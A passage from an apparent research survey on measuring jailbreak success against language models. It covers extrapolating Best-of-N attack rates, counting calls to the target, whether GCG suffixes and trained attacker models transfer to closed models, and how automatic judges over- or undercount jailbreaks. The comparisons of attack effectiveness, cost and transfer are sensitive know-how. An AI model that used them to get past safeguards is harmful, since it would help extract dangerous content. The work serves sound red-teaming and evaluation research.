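In practice, the chance of success per attempt differs a lot between behaviours, so the share still unbroken does not shrink exponentially, as it would if every behaviour had the same chance. Suppose half of the behaviours have a 10% chance per attempt and half have 0.1%. One attempt succeeds about 5% of the time on average. If that average applied to every behaviour, 50 attempts would break 92% of them. The actual figure is 52%, because 50 attempts break nearly all of the easy half but only about 5% of the hard half. After 1,000 attempts, 82% are broken.

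Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to make predictions. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. For large budgets, the ASR with N attempts then follows from the ASR with a smaller number n:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

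The exponent α describes how quickly the share of unbroken behaviours shrinks as attempts increase, and testers can estimate it from the number of successes on each behaviour. If 100 attempts break 60% of the behaviours and α is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should break 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

One method uses the results of 100 attempts to predict an attack's success rate over 1,000. In tests on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, its predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points. It fails because it predicts that an attack with no success on a request in 100 attempts will never succeed on it. The combinatorial formula can't make predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 because it only works for budgets up to the number of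 replies collected.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. For randomly altered prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted that 466 attempts would break 95% of behaviours, and the actual number was 484. The number of attempts is a useful measure of difficulty for people who test models repeatedly, but α depends on the attack, target, judge and list of behaviours, so each new combination needs its own measurement.

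### Counting calls to the target

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object to measuring an attack's difficulty by its total FLOPs. An attacker can run a small model at home as often as they like, but each call to a commercial model may hit a rate limit or lead to a warning or a suspended account. Outsiders also don't know how many FLOPs a closed model uses. *Fair ASR* therefore compares black-box attacks by the number of calls to the target, and reports calls to the attacker's own model separately.

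The ranking of attacks depended heavily on the budget. With up to five calls on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP broke 60.5% of behaviours and Best-of-N broke 43.5%. With up to 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where randomly altered prompts overtook a trained attacker model by the fifteenth attempt. On newer models, the difference at small budgets can be large. With up to 20 calls on GPT-5, TAP broke 50% of JailbreakBench behaviours and Best-of-N only 7%, though TAP also used an average of 45 calls to its attacker model per request.

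Among the attacks that use a second model, none made the fewest calls to both that model and the target. ReNeLLM needed only about four target calls per request, but it may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it. PAIR sent more prompts to the target but did less work on each. An attacker worried about losing an account would prefer ReNeLLM, and one with limited computing power might prefer PAIR.

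He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls leaves out the number of tokens, the price of access and the work of writing templates. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) measures tokens per query. PAIR again appears resource-intensive by this measure, while several other attacks had competitive success rates with far fewer tokens. Prices are easier to interpret, and some testers give them. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running Best-of-N with 100 samples on GPT-4o at $9, for a success rate of 50%, and FAR.AI's leaderboard of commercial products also lists costs in dollars.

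### Does a higher cost deter anyone?

Researchers disagree about whether the effort needed for a successful attack matters. Nasr and colleagues put no cap on an attacker's computing power and deliberately don't measure how hard a defence is to break, except when the barrier is on the scale of cryptography. Ehghaghi and colleagues appeal to a different tradition in security, which judges a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. On this view, attackers weigh effort against reward, so an imperfect defence is enough if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth.

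The run times reported in *Risk Under Pressure* support Nasr and colleagues. A GCG run over 200 behaviours took three to ten hours on a single GPU, or one to three minutes per behaviour. PAIR and the templates took 9 to 18 seconds. A standard GCG run would take much longer, perhaps hours, but that would hardly stop someone who seriously wanted help with a weapon.

A work factor also has to be based on the known attack that needs the least compute, because attackers can choose their method. For Qwen2.5-7B in this study, that is the template attack, at 23 TFLOPs, and the work factor would stay the same if GCG needed more compute. The compute required also falls when someone finds a better method, as the savings from extra sampling show. An attacker may not need to repeat the computation for each request, because a universal suffix or a trained attacker model can serve for many. *Risk Under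 Pressure* also found that suffixes computed on a small surrogate sometimes worked on a larger model.

Still, the resources an attack needs can matter to people who are less determined or have more requests to make. Someone acting on impulse may give up after a few refusals, and someone who wants thousands of harmful replies has to pay for every failed attempt. A limit on calls can also be a much stronger barrier than the computation required. Best-of-N's results with 10,000 samples on a closed model are only relevant to attackers who can send that many prompts before the provider notices. So even if Nasr and colleagues' standard is the right one for capable attackers, the work factor is useful for judging how many others a defence will deter, provided that it measures the resource they are short of.

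Often that resource is skill, which FLOPs don't measure. Limbach and colleagues count human effort separately, including writing prompts and getting complicated software to work. In the comparison by He and colleagues, eight hand-written templates that disguise requests as programming tasks broke an average of 91% of behaviours on five models, with at most eight calls for each behaviour. Best-of-N averaged 81% with up to 100 calls. The templates need few calls and little computation, but somebody had to invent them. Once they are public, anyone can copy them, but an attacker facing a new defence may need an expert again.

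## Does one kind of test predict what the other would find?

Running both white-box and black-box attacks on every model takes a lot of computation, so testers would like to know whether one kind can replace the other. There are three ways it might. A prompt computed on an open model might also jailbreak a closed one, white-box scores might rank models in the same order as black-box scores, or both kinds of attack might break the same behaviours on a given model. Any one of these can hold without the others. For example, even if each suffix GCG finds works on only one model, how easily GCG finds them might still show which models are more robust.

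### Moving a suffix to another model

The idea that white-box results carry over to closed models goes back to the original GCG paper. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and found that the same suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. This led to a belief that GCG suffixes transfer to almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested that belief on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

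They recreated three of the original set-ups, computed three suffixes with each, and measured how much a suffix added to the success rate of plain requests:

ΔASR = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it,

where negative values count as zero. If a model answers 20% of harmful requests anyway and 25% with the suffix, the suffix gets credit for only 5 points. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B the average gain was zero. Developers had trained these three for safety with reinforcement learning from human feedback or a similar method, together called preference optimisation. MPT and Guanaco had no such safety training.

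Meade and colleagues replicated some of the original results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. So the original experiments seem sound, but most of their targets were easy to attack.

Suffixes computed on the preference-trained models themselves didn't transfer reliably either, not even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But many of these suffixes barely worked on the model they were computed on. On Llama 2 13B, three suffixes computed on that model raised the success rate by an average of 4 points. A suffix that fails on its own model will hardly work on another, so these results may reflect GCG's weak search more than a lack of transfer. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist.

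*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports much better transfer with a different optimiser. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 or Vicuna had high success rates on several other models, including MPT and GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues also saw transfer to those two models, so the papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) include more recent targets. They sent six models prompts from several white-box attacks, with up to 15 attempts for each of the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. For comparison, they sent plain requests equally often. One set of attack prompts came from the method by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which combines a suffix with a hand-written template.

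| Prompt | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 22% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| GCG | 40% | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| I-GCG, a later version of GCG | 8% | 74% | 8% | 2% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 9% | 44% |

GCG's prompts worked almost every time on GPT-3.5, but on Claude they did no better than plain requests (the difference between 2% and 5% is only three behaviours). On Llama 3, I-GCG did clearly worse than plain requests, so a suffix from another model can make a refusal more likely. Of these methods, only the one with a hand-written template did well on Claude, perhaps because ordinary language transfers between models better than gibberish, but it failed on GPT-4o.

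None of these rates is a good guide to what black-box attackers could do. A set of templates that disguise the request succeeded on 98% of behaviours on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude, with up to 36 attempts. The 15% for GCG would have been far too low as an estimate of GPT-4o's vulnerability. Luo and Han left out the most advanced closed models, partly because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs.

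The transfer test in *Risk Under Pressure* also found a large drop. GCG broke 99% of HarmBench behaviours on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but suffixes from a surrogate, probably that same model, broke 15% on Qwen3-8B, and 6% of those in JailbreakBench. The paper's section on models gives the surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, but the results, tables and figures all give Qwen2.5-0.5B. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw the success rate level off and concluded that the limit was the quality of the suffixes and the target's robustness, not computation. However, each suffix had at most ten steps of optimisation, so a longer search might have produced better ones.

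How well a jailbreak's strength on a surrogate model predicts its success on a target depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares 20 open-weight models in pairs. For each pair, it measures the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the surrogate doesn't help predict success, and 1 means perfect prediction. The value rose with the similarity of the two models, and very similar models never showed weak transfer. Outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's internals, so they may not know which open model is similar enough to use as a surrogate.

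Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 worked better on a less robust Qwen model than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. A failed transfer from a less robust surrogate is therefore poor evidence that the target is robust.

Some jailbreaks still seem to transfer to leading models. The description of a September 2026 podcast, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". But it doesn't specify whether the jailbreaks were computed suffixes or ordinary text, and it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

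### Moving a trained attacker

An attacker can also transfer a model that writes new prompts, rather than finished prompts. Limbach and colleagues tried this on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an additional content filter, using the attacker model they had trained on targets' replies. They allowed 128 attempts per behaviour. An attacker model trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of behaviours, while one trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85%. Without training, the attacker model succeeded on 27.5%.

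It is surprising that practising on a different model worked better than practising on the target. Limbach and colleagues suggest that Qwen, being less robust, gave the attacker more successes to learn from early in training. Chance is another possible explanation. The percentages fit a test on the study's 40 held-out behaviours, in which case the two attackers were only three behaviours apart. The more important result is that training on Qwen worked about as well as training on GLM, since it let the attacker do all its practice, more than 90,000 prompts, without sending any to GLM. (A human check of replies covered the attacker trained on GLM, not the one trained on Qwen, and lowered its success rate somewhat.)

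Attacks transferred well between other pairs of models when source and target were about equally robust, and less well when their robustness differed a lot. Attackers trained on weak models hadn't learned to get past strong defences, and attackers trained on strong defences did worse on weak models than attackers trained on those models.

The study also included AmpleGCG, a model trained to write suffixes like those from GCG. With 512 attempts per behaviour, it succeeded on 8% of the 60 training behaviours against Qwen2.5-32B and 2% against Llama-3-8B. Success therefore depends on what an attacker has learned as well as on whether it was trained and how many attempts it gets. Learned methods for writing GCG-style suffixes seem to transfer poorly to newer models.

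Limbach and colleagues' attacker used only Qwen's replies, not its weights. Their result is therefore good evidence that an open model can serve as a practice target, but it doesn't show that white-box attacks transfer well.

### Do the two kinds of test rank models the same way?

For choosing between models, or between versions of one model, a test only needs to put them in the right order. Researchers measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

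ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If two tests rank four models identically except for swapping the last two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, asked whether tests that need little compute could predict the result of one that needs far more. The larger test combined six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a collection of human-written templates. It sent 727 prompts for each of 300 AdvBench requests to each of 33 open models, more than 7 million attempts in all. A request counted as broken if two separate judges agreed that at least one of its prompts had succeeded.

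The study compared the full set of attacks with three faster tests. The first sent the plain request once. The second started the model's reply with an agreeable opening and let the model continue. The third was an embedding attack, which needs access to the model's weights. Testing one request on a high-end GPU took about 29 minutes with the full set of attacks, about five seconds with the embedding attack and one second with either of the other two tests.

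Plain requests ranked the models most accurately. Across models from six families, their rank correlation with the full set of attacks was 0.94, against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two low-compute tests. Most models answered fewer than 5% of the plain requests, so that rate greatly underestimated the attacks' success, even though it put the models in nearly the right order. The embedding attack predicted the actual success rates better.

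Tests that use plain requests need a large sample, because robust models answer so few of them. If a model answers 1% of such requests, a test of 50 requests has a 61% chance of getting no answers, which makes the model look the same as one that never answers. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 5%. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests gave the best rankings only with samples of 50 or more.

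Nearly all of the 33 models were small, and a dozen were versions of Llama 3 8B that the team had saved at different stages or lengths of safety training, so the models were not independent cases. The compute-intensive test also mixed white-box and black-box attacks, so its correlation with the embedding attack doesn't show whether white-box scores predict black-box ones.

Tests that use plain harmful requests can also miss important differences between kinds of training. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on replies from the safety-trained version. The resulting model answered 0.2% of plain harmful requests across five benchmarks, compared with 1% for Starling. But models trained only to imitate example answers, as this one was, were as a group much easier to break with GCG than preference-trained models like Starling.

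*Risk Under Pressure* allows a more direct comparison of white-box and black-box rankings. The rank correlation calculated from its HarmBench success rates for nine models is 0.92 between GCG and templates and 0.71 between GCG and PAIR. Most of the disagreement between GCG and PAIR comes from Qwen3-4B, and excluding that model raises their correlation to 0.95.

That exception matters to developers because the two attacks give opposite results on whether extra safety training helped this model. The training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%, which matches its opposite effects on the computation each attack needed. The same reversal appeared on JailbreakBench. In this study, changing the attack affected the ranking of models more than changing the list of behaviours. Changing the list hardly affected the ranking, with correlations of at least 0.96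 for each attack's success rates, though the two lists share some behaviours.

High correlations can also come mainly from large differences between models. In the comparison by Limbach and colleagues, GCG and Best-of-N have a linear correlation of about 0.85 across three undefended and three specially defended models. Both attacks do much better on the undefended models, and that alone produces a high correlation. Yet Llama-3-8B looks more robust than both Qwen models under GCG and less robust than both under Best-of-N. A white-box score can therefore be a decent guide to which of two models is safer when they differ greatly, but a bad one when they are close.

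### Predicting unseen attacks by altering the model

A tester who has the weights can also change the model itself. Che and colleagues propose testing language models with "tampering" attacks, which alter a model's weights or its internal states, much as engineers sometimes test bridges under heavier loads than they expect in use. They reason that if a few steps of retraining bring back a harmful ability, a prompt that nobody has found yet might do so too.

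Most of their evidence comes from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions for each method, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then ran five attacks that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

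The results of several tampering attacks, including changing internal states, deleting some of the weights, and retraining on harmless text, correlated with those of the prompt-based attacks. Retraining on biology papers predicted the prompt-based results less well but gave a cautious estimate of them. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two such retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack.

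The UK AI Security Institute then provided an attack that most of the team had no access to. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Success on the original biology test was mostly a poor predictor of results on the institute's own biology test, so the method seems to work better for new attacks than for new tasks.

Results from the prompt-based attacks were also strongly correlated with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. These attacks included both GCG and a version of PAIR, so in this experiment white-box and black-box attacks gave largely similar results about which models were robust. But Che and colleagues had changed PAIR to write a single suffix for all questions, which made it more like GCG than usual. The attacks also recovered knowledge instead of overcoming refusals, and all the models came from Llama 3 8B.

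For jailbreaks, the comparison covered only nine models, again all versions of Llama 3 8B, and showed no clear correlation between tampering and ordinary prompt-based attacks. There may still be one, because with nine models the usual statistical test can't distinguish a correlation below about 0.67 from zero. Retraining beat the best of the five prompt-based attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was a model that someone had already trained to answer everything.

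Tampering's success rate did correlate with that of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, but generally didn't exceed it. Tampering is supposed to give a cautious estimate of how well prompt-based attacks can do, and it failed to do so for Cascade, the strongest one in the jailbreak experiment. It may still be a useful warning, but it isn't an upper bound on the success of prompt-based attacks.

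### Do they break the same behaviours?

Two attacks may succeed on different requests even if they rank models identically. This matters to developers who want to find and fix particular weaknesses. There is little direct evidence on this, because the comparisons of GCG with black-box attacks described so far report a total for each attack, not which behaviours both attacks elicited.

The totals alone don't determine how many behaviours both attacks broke. On Llama-3-8B, GCG broke 32 of Limbach and colleagues' 60 training behaviours and Best-of-N broke 44. The overlap could be as small as 16 behaviours (32 + 44 − 60), in which case the two attacks together broke all 60, or as large as 32, in which case GCG broke none that Best-of-N missed.

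The closest evidence on individual behaviours comes from *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which tests GCG-style suffixes computed for one request on other requests, with 100 random starts. On Vicuna and Llama 2, successes were concentrated among some requests that were vulnerable to many suffixes and some suffixes that worked on many requests. This suggests that some behaviours are generally easier to elicit, which would make the successes of different attacks overlap. But the suffixes all came from the same kind of search, so the overlap with PAIR or a template could be much smaller. Black-box attacks clearly don't all fail on the same requests, since Souly and colleagues gained from combining their 37 jailbreaks.

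A strong correlation across models doesn't rule out such differences. Suppose attacks A and B are tried on ten behaviours, numbered 1 to 10, with three models:

| Model | Broken by A | Broken by B | ASR of each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 2 | 9 and 10 | 20% |
| Y | 1 to 3 | 8 to 10 | 30% |
| Z | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 50% |

The two attacks have identical success rates on every model, so their rates correlate perfectly, but they never break the same behaviour. The correlation uses only each attack's success rate, which doesn't record which behaviours failed. If a model's general level of safety training affects both attacks, their success rates will rise and fall together. Which behaviours each attack breaks can depend on something else, such as whether the attack disguises alarming words in the request. A developer who tested model Z only with A and fixed all five failures would still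 have a model that B breaks half the time.

Averages can hide changes in individual categories. In *Risk Under Pressure*, extra safety training reduced the share of behaviours that templates broke on Qwen3-4B only from 86% to 83%. But it became much harder to get harassment requests answered, while the attack succeeded more often per unit of computation on cybercrime requests.

Attacks are partly random, so comparing one list of behaviours broken by GCG with one broken by PAIR is not enough to measure their overlap. If an attack has an even chance of breaking each behaviour on each run, two runs will each break about half the behaviours, but both will break the same behaviour only about a quarter of the time. Little overlap between GCG and PAIR would therefore point to different weaknesses only if two runs of GCG, or two of PAIR, overlapped more. JailbreakBench's public repository already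 contains some of the necessary data.

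## Can the counted successes be trusted?

All the success rates compared so far depend on judges to decide which replies were harmful. Judges make more mistakes with some attacks and models than with others, which can make a weak attack look strong or a robust model look vulnerable. If a judge made the same share of mistakes in every test, its scores would be too high or too low but would usually still rank attacks and models correctly.

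### How automatic judges work

The simplest judge searches a reply for standard refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) shows how easily this goes wrong. In its example, a user asks for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent, and the model instead warns parents to keep detergent away from children. The reply is a refusal, but it contains none of the listed phrases, so the judge counts it as a jailbreak.

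Most recent studies use a language model as the judge. HarmBench uses a classifier trained to output yes or no for a given behaviour and reply. JailbreakBench uses a general-purpose model to give one overall verdict, while StrongREJECT uses separate ratings. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes a newer method, JADES, which splits the request into sub-questions, finds the sentences in the reply that address each one, scores them and combines the scores by weight.

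Attacks make judging harder because they change the content and style of replies as well as the chance of a refusal. Some replies are garbled, especially those from Circuit Breakers. While choosing a judge, Limbach and colleagues found that the judge Aegis counted empty replies as successes. Two versions of Llama Guard gave high harmfulness scores to toxic gibberish from Circuit Breakers.

In role-play, a model may describe a crime only as part of a story, which makes it unclear whether the attack succeeded. According to Mu, one common judge counts fictional or incomplete help as a success, while another requires a sufficiently complete answer.

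Replies that open agreeably without helping can also fool a judge. In another example from Davis and colleagues, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on other people's hacked devices without being noticed. The reply began by agreeing but then explained how to investigate a theft from one's own wallet, and a language model judge counted it as a success. Judges can also miss harmful replies, and Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

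Even with identical instructions, the measured success rate can depend on which model does the judging. Davis and colleagues tried three small models as judges of I-GCG, a white-box attack, and got success rates from 6% to 88%. In their alternative procedure, a model reconstructs the request from the reply alone, then picks which request, if any, matches the original from a set containing its reconstruction and similar decoys. This reduced the spread for I-GCG from 82 percentage points to 12, but it misses some real jailbreaks when the reply has too little detail to reconstruct the request.

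### How accurate are judges on typical replies?

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and recall is the share of really harmful replies that the judge flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges on 596 replies that human annotators had labelled. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of replies a judge flags for each one that is really harmful:

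| Judge | Precision | Recall | Flagged for every 100 harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 84% | 97% | 117 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, with instructions | 81% | 65% | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions | 94% | 17% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with instructions | 89% | 6% | 7 |

HarmBench's classifier counted too many successes, and the other three judges counted too few. The replies came from the classifier's own validation set, which may favour it, and the other judges were small models whose instructions Gao hadn't tuned. Still, anyone who used the smallest model as a judge would have concluded that the attacks hardly ever worked.

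Some judges match human labels much more often. Mu compared six methods on 400 human-labelled replies, including refusals, and used the same 27-billion-parameter model for the five methods that need a general-purpose judge. JADES matched the human labels 92% of the time, StrongREJECT 90% and HarmBench's classifier 88%. On a second set of 330 replies with no refusals, JADES reached 95% and StrongREJECT 93%.

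High accuracy can be misleading on the second set. Only 73 of its replies were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 86% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were harmless.

Good judges can also undercount jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a check of three automatic evaluators, used together, against 600 human labels. The evaluators agreed with people on 89% of replies and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones, but they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. Missed jailbreaks make a measured success rate an even looser lower bound on vulnerability.

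### What people found in the flagged replies

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench behaviours. The attacks were plain requests with repeated sampling, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, Best-of-N and PAIR. People labelled 6,642 replies on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, with 3 meaning that the model gave some relevant information with heavy caveats.

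The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also notes that the number of replies falls from level 1 to level 5, which fits the counts but not the printed percentages. So only about a fifth of the replies were harmful, even though the labellers counted willing but factually wrong answers as harmful.

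Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. Half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and most judges did little better. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

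These results come from a labelled set that leaves out nearly all the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so they don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. Labelling every reply would have taken too long, so people labelled only those that a version of StrongREJECT had already scored above 0.5. If a test produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 contested replies, a judge that gets every refusal right and 55% of the contested replies right is 95.5% accurate overall.

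The selection also makes judges that resemble StrongREJECT look inaccurate. StrongREJECT had flagged every reply in the balanced set, so it would score 50% there. Any judge that always agreed with it would also score 50%, however many refusals both had correctly dismissed. The low accuracies therefore show that the other judges share many of StrongREJECT's false positives. They don't measure how precise each judge is on the replies it would flag itself, or anything about harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

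This is still a serious problem for attack success rates, because they count only the replies the judge flags. In the example above, the 900 refusals raise the judge's accuracy, but all the reported successes come from the 100 contested replies.

Mu's second set also excluded refusals, yet the best judges did well on it. One difference is that a judge's mistakes hadn't determined which replies were in this set. Mu also used a much larger model to apply StrongREJECT's instructions and tested different attacks. It isn't clear which difference matters most, but the 90% and coin-flip results can both be correct for the replies they were measured on.

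Using several judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that the other three judges all got wrong.

### Why the mistakes favour some attacks

Attacks that collect many replies give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks a harmless reply as a success with probability ε, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n harmless replies is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated attempts.

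Suppose the judge's false positive rate, ε, is 0.1%, which is excellent by ordinary standards. An error rate that low hardly matters for a single reply. But with 512 replies per behaviour, the judge would report successes on 40% of behaviours even if the model never wrote anything harmful. With 10,000 replies, it would report successes on nearly 100%.

Best-of-N is especially prone to false positives. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack. This doesn't directly discredit the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues had checked flagged replies by hand. But many later comparisons of Best-of-N with GCG relied on automatic judges alone.

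Optimising against a judge, as REINFORCE-GCG does, can also produce false positives. JailJudge's result was 48% for this attack and 64% for ordinary GCG, which fits that concern. Schwinn and colleagues class PAIR among the attacks that don't use judge feedback, but the original version calls a judge after every prompt.

They also found that people rated flagged replies from later in an attack no more harmful than flagged replies from the beginning. The attacks may have been getting better at triggering the judge's flag rather than at producing harmful replies. However, they note in the appendix that they selected only flagged replies, so the early ones were already mostly non-refusals. The attacks may instead have become better at preventing refusals without making the answers more harmful.

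The threshold for success matters here, as it did for Circuit Breakers. On Qwen2.5-32B, Limbach and colleagues found that GCG had a success rate of 68% and Best-of-N 45% when a reply had to score above 0.8 on StrongREJECT to count as a success. With a threshold of 0.5, Best-of-N came out ahead, succeeding on all 60 training behaviours while GCG succeeded on 95%.

### Why they favour some models

The same problem affects comparisons of models. If a tester collects one reply per behaviour, and a share α of the replies is really harmful, the expected success rate is

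ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, for which α is 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures follow if the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR 0.16 on the first system, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide the difference.

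Something similar seems to have happened in a real comparison. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, reanalysed a 2024 study by Guan and colleagues that included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to an automatic judge, o1 responded safely to about 88% of StrongREJECT's requests and Claude to 79%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the models were equally safe. According to human reviewers, the figures were 92% and 90%, and chance could easily explain the difference. The judge had wrongly marked down both models, but Claude more. (The team estimated the automatic results from a chart, so they are approximate.)

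A larger comparison suggests that such differences are common. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and used both HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT to judge about 5.3 million replies. StrongREJECT generally gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest, but the gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The choice of judge can therefore change the ranking of attacks or models, though without human labels these results don't show which judge was right.

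### Correcting for false positives

People can check some of the flagged replies and use the results to correct the success rate. If a share p of flagged replies is really harmful, and a behaviour has K flagged replies, the chance that at least one of them is a real success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With a precision of 0.2, the chance that the attack worked is 20% after one flagged reply and 89% after ten. Limbach and colleagues average this chance over all behaviours to get a corrected success rate. Suppose an attack gets one flagged reply for the first of three behaviours, ten for the second and none for the third. The uncorrected success rate is 67%, and the corrected rate is (0.2 + 0.89 + 0)/3, or about 36%.

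The simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the precision, gives 13% in this example. It is right if the attack stops at its first flagged reply, because K is then 1 for every apparent success, but too severe if there are several flagged replies per behaviour. Best-of-N fell from first to last place under this correction. That result shows that a single flagged reply is weak evidence of a real success, but not how Best-of-N would rank if testers collected several flagged replies for each behaviour, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend.

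The formula with K assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. For 100 behaviours with ten flagged replies each and a precision of 0.2, it gives about 89 behaviours that are really broken. This is about right if the real successes are scattered at random across the replies. But if the judge is right about all ten replies for 20 behaviours and wrong about all ten for the other 80, the precision is still 0.2 and only 20 behaviours are really broken.

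The second case is probably closer to the truth than complete independence. A judge that mistakes a safety warning about one request for harmful advice is likely to do so again when the model repeats the warning. The large differences in judge accuracy between behaviours, and the unanimous mistakes on some of them, also suggest that errors are correlated. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated and that precision may vary between behaviours. Both can make the corrected rate too high. The correction also ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, which has the opposite effect.

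Checking every flagged reply avoids the assumption. Limbach and colleagues were able to do this in one case, when they attacked Circuit Breakers with the untrained version of their attacker model and 128 attempts per behaviour, because StrongREJECT scored only 65 replies above 0.8. The success rate based on the judge's scores was 36.7%, about three times the 11.7% based on human labels.

This is the source of the paper's statement that judges can overstate success by "up to 213%". The percentages match 22 and 7 of 60 behaviours, so the result depends on 15 disputed behaviours and one defence known for producing garbled text. One of the authors did all the annotation, without knowing which attack or model had produced each reply. The result is good evidence that even a strict threshold can leave many false positives, but it isn't a typical error rate.

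For the trained attacker, the team labelled samples and used the formula to correct the success rates. The corrected rates were lower, but training still clearly improved the attack, including on Circuit Breakers. The attacker is therefore unlikely to have learned only to fool the judge.

### When the set-ups differ

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may not be comparable because of technical details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups and the same 100 HarmBench behaviours:

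| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat formatting | 77% |
| Default formatting from a popular software library | 85% |
| Meta's formatting, with model weights stored less precisely | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

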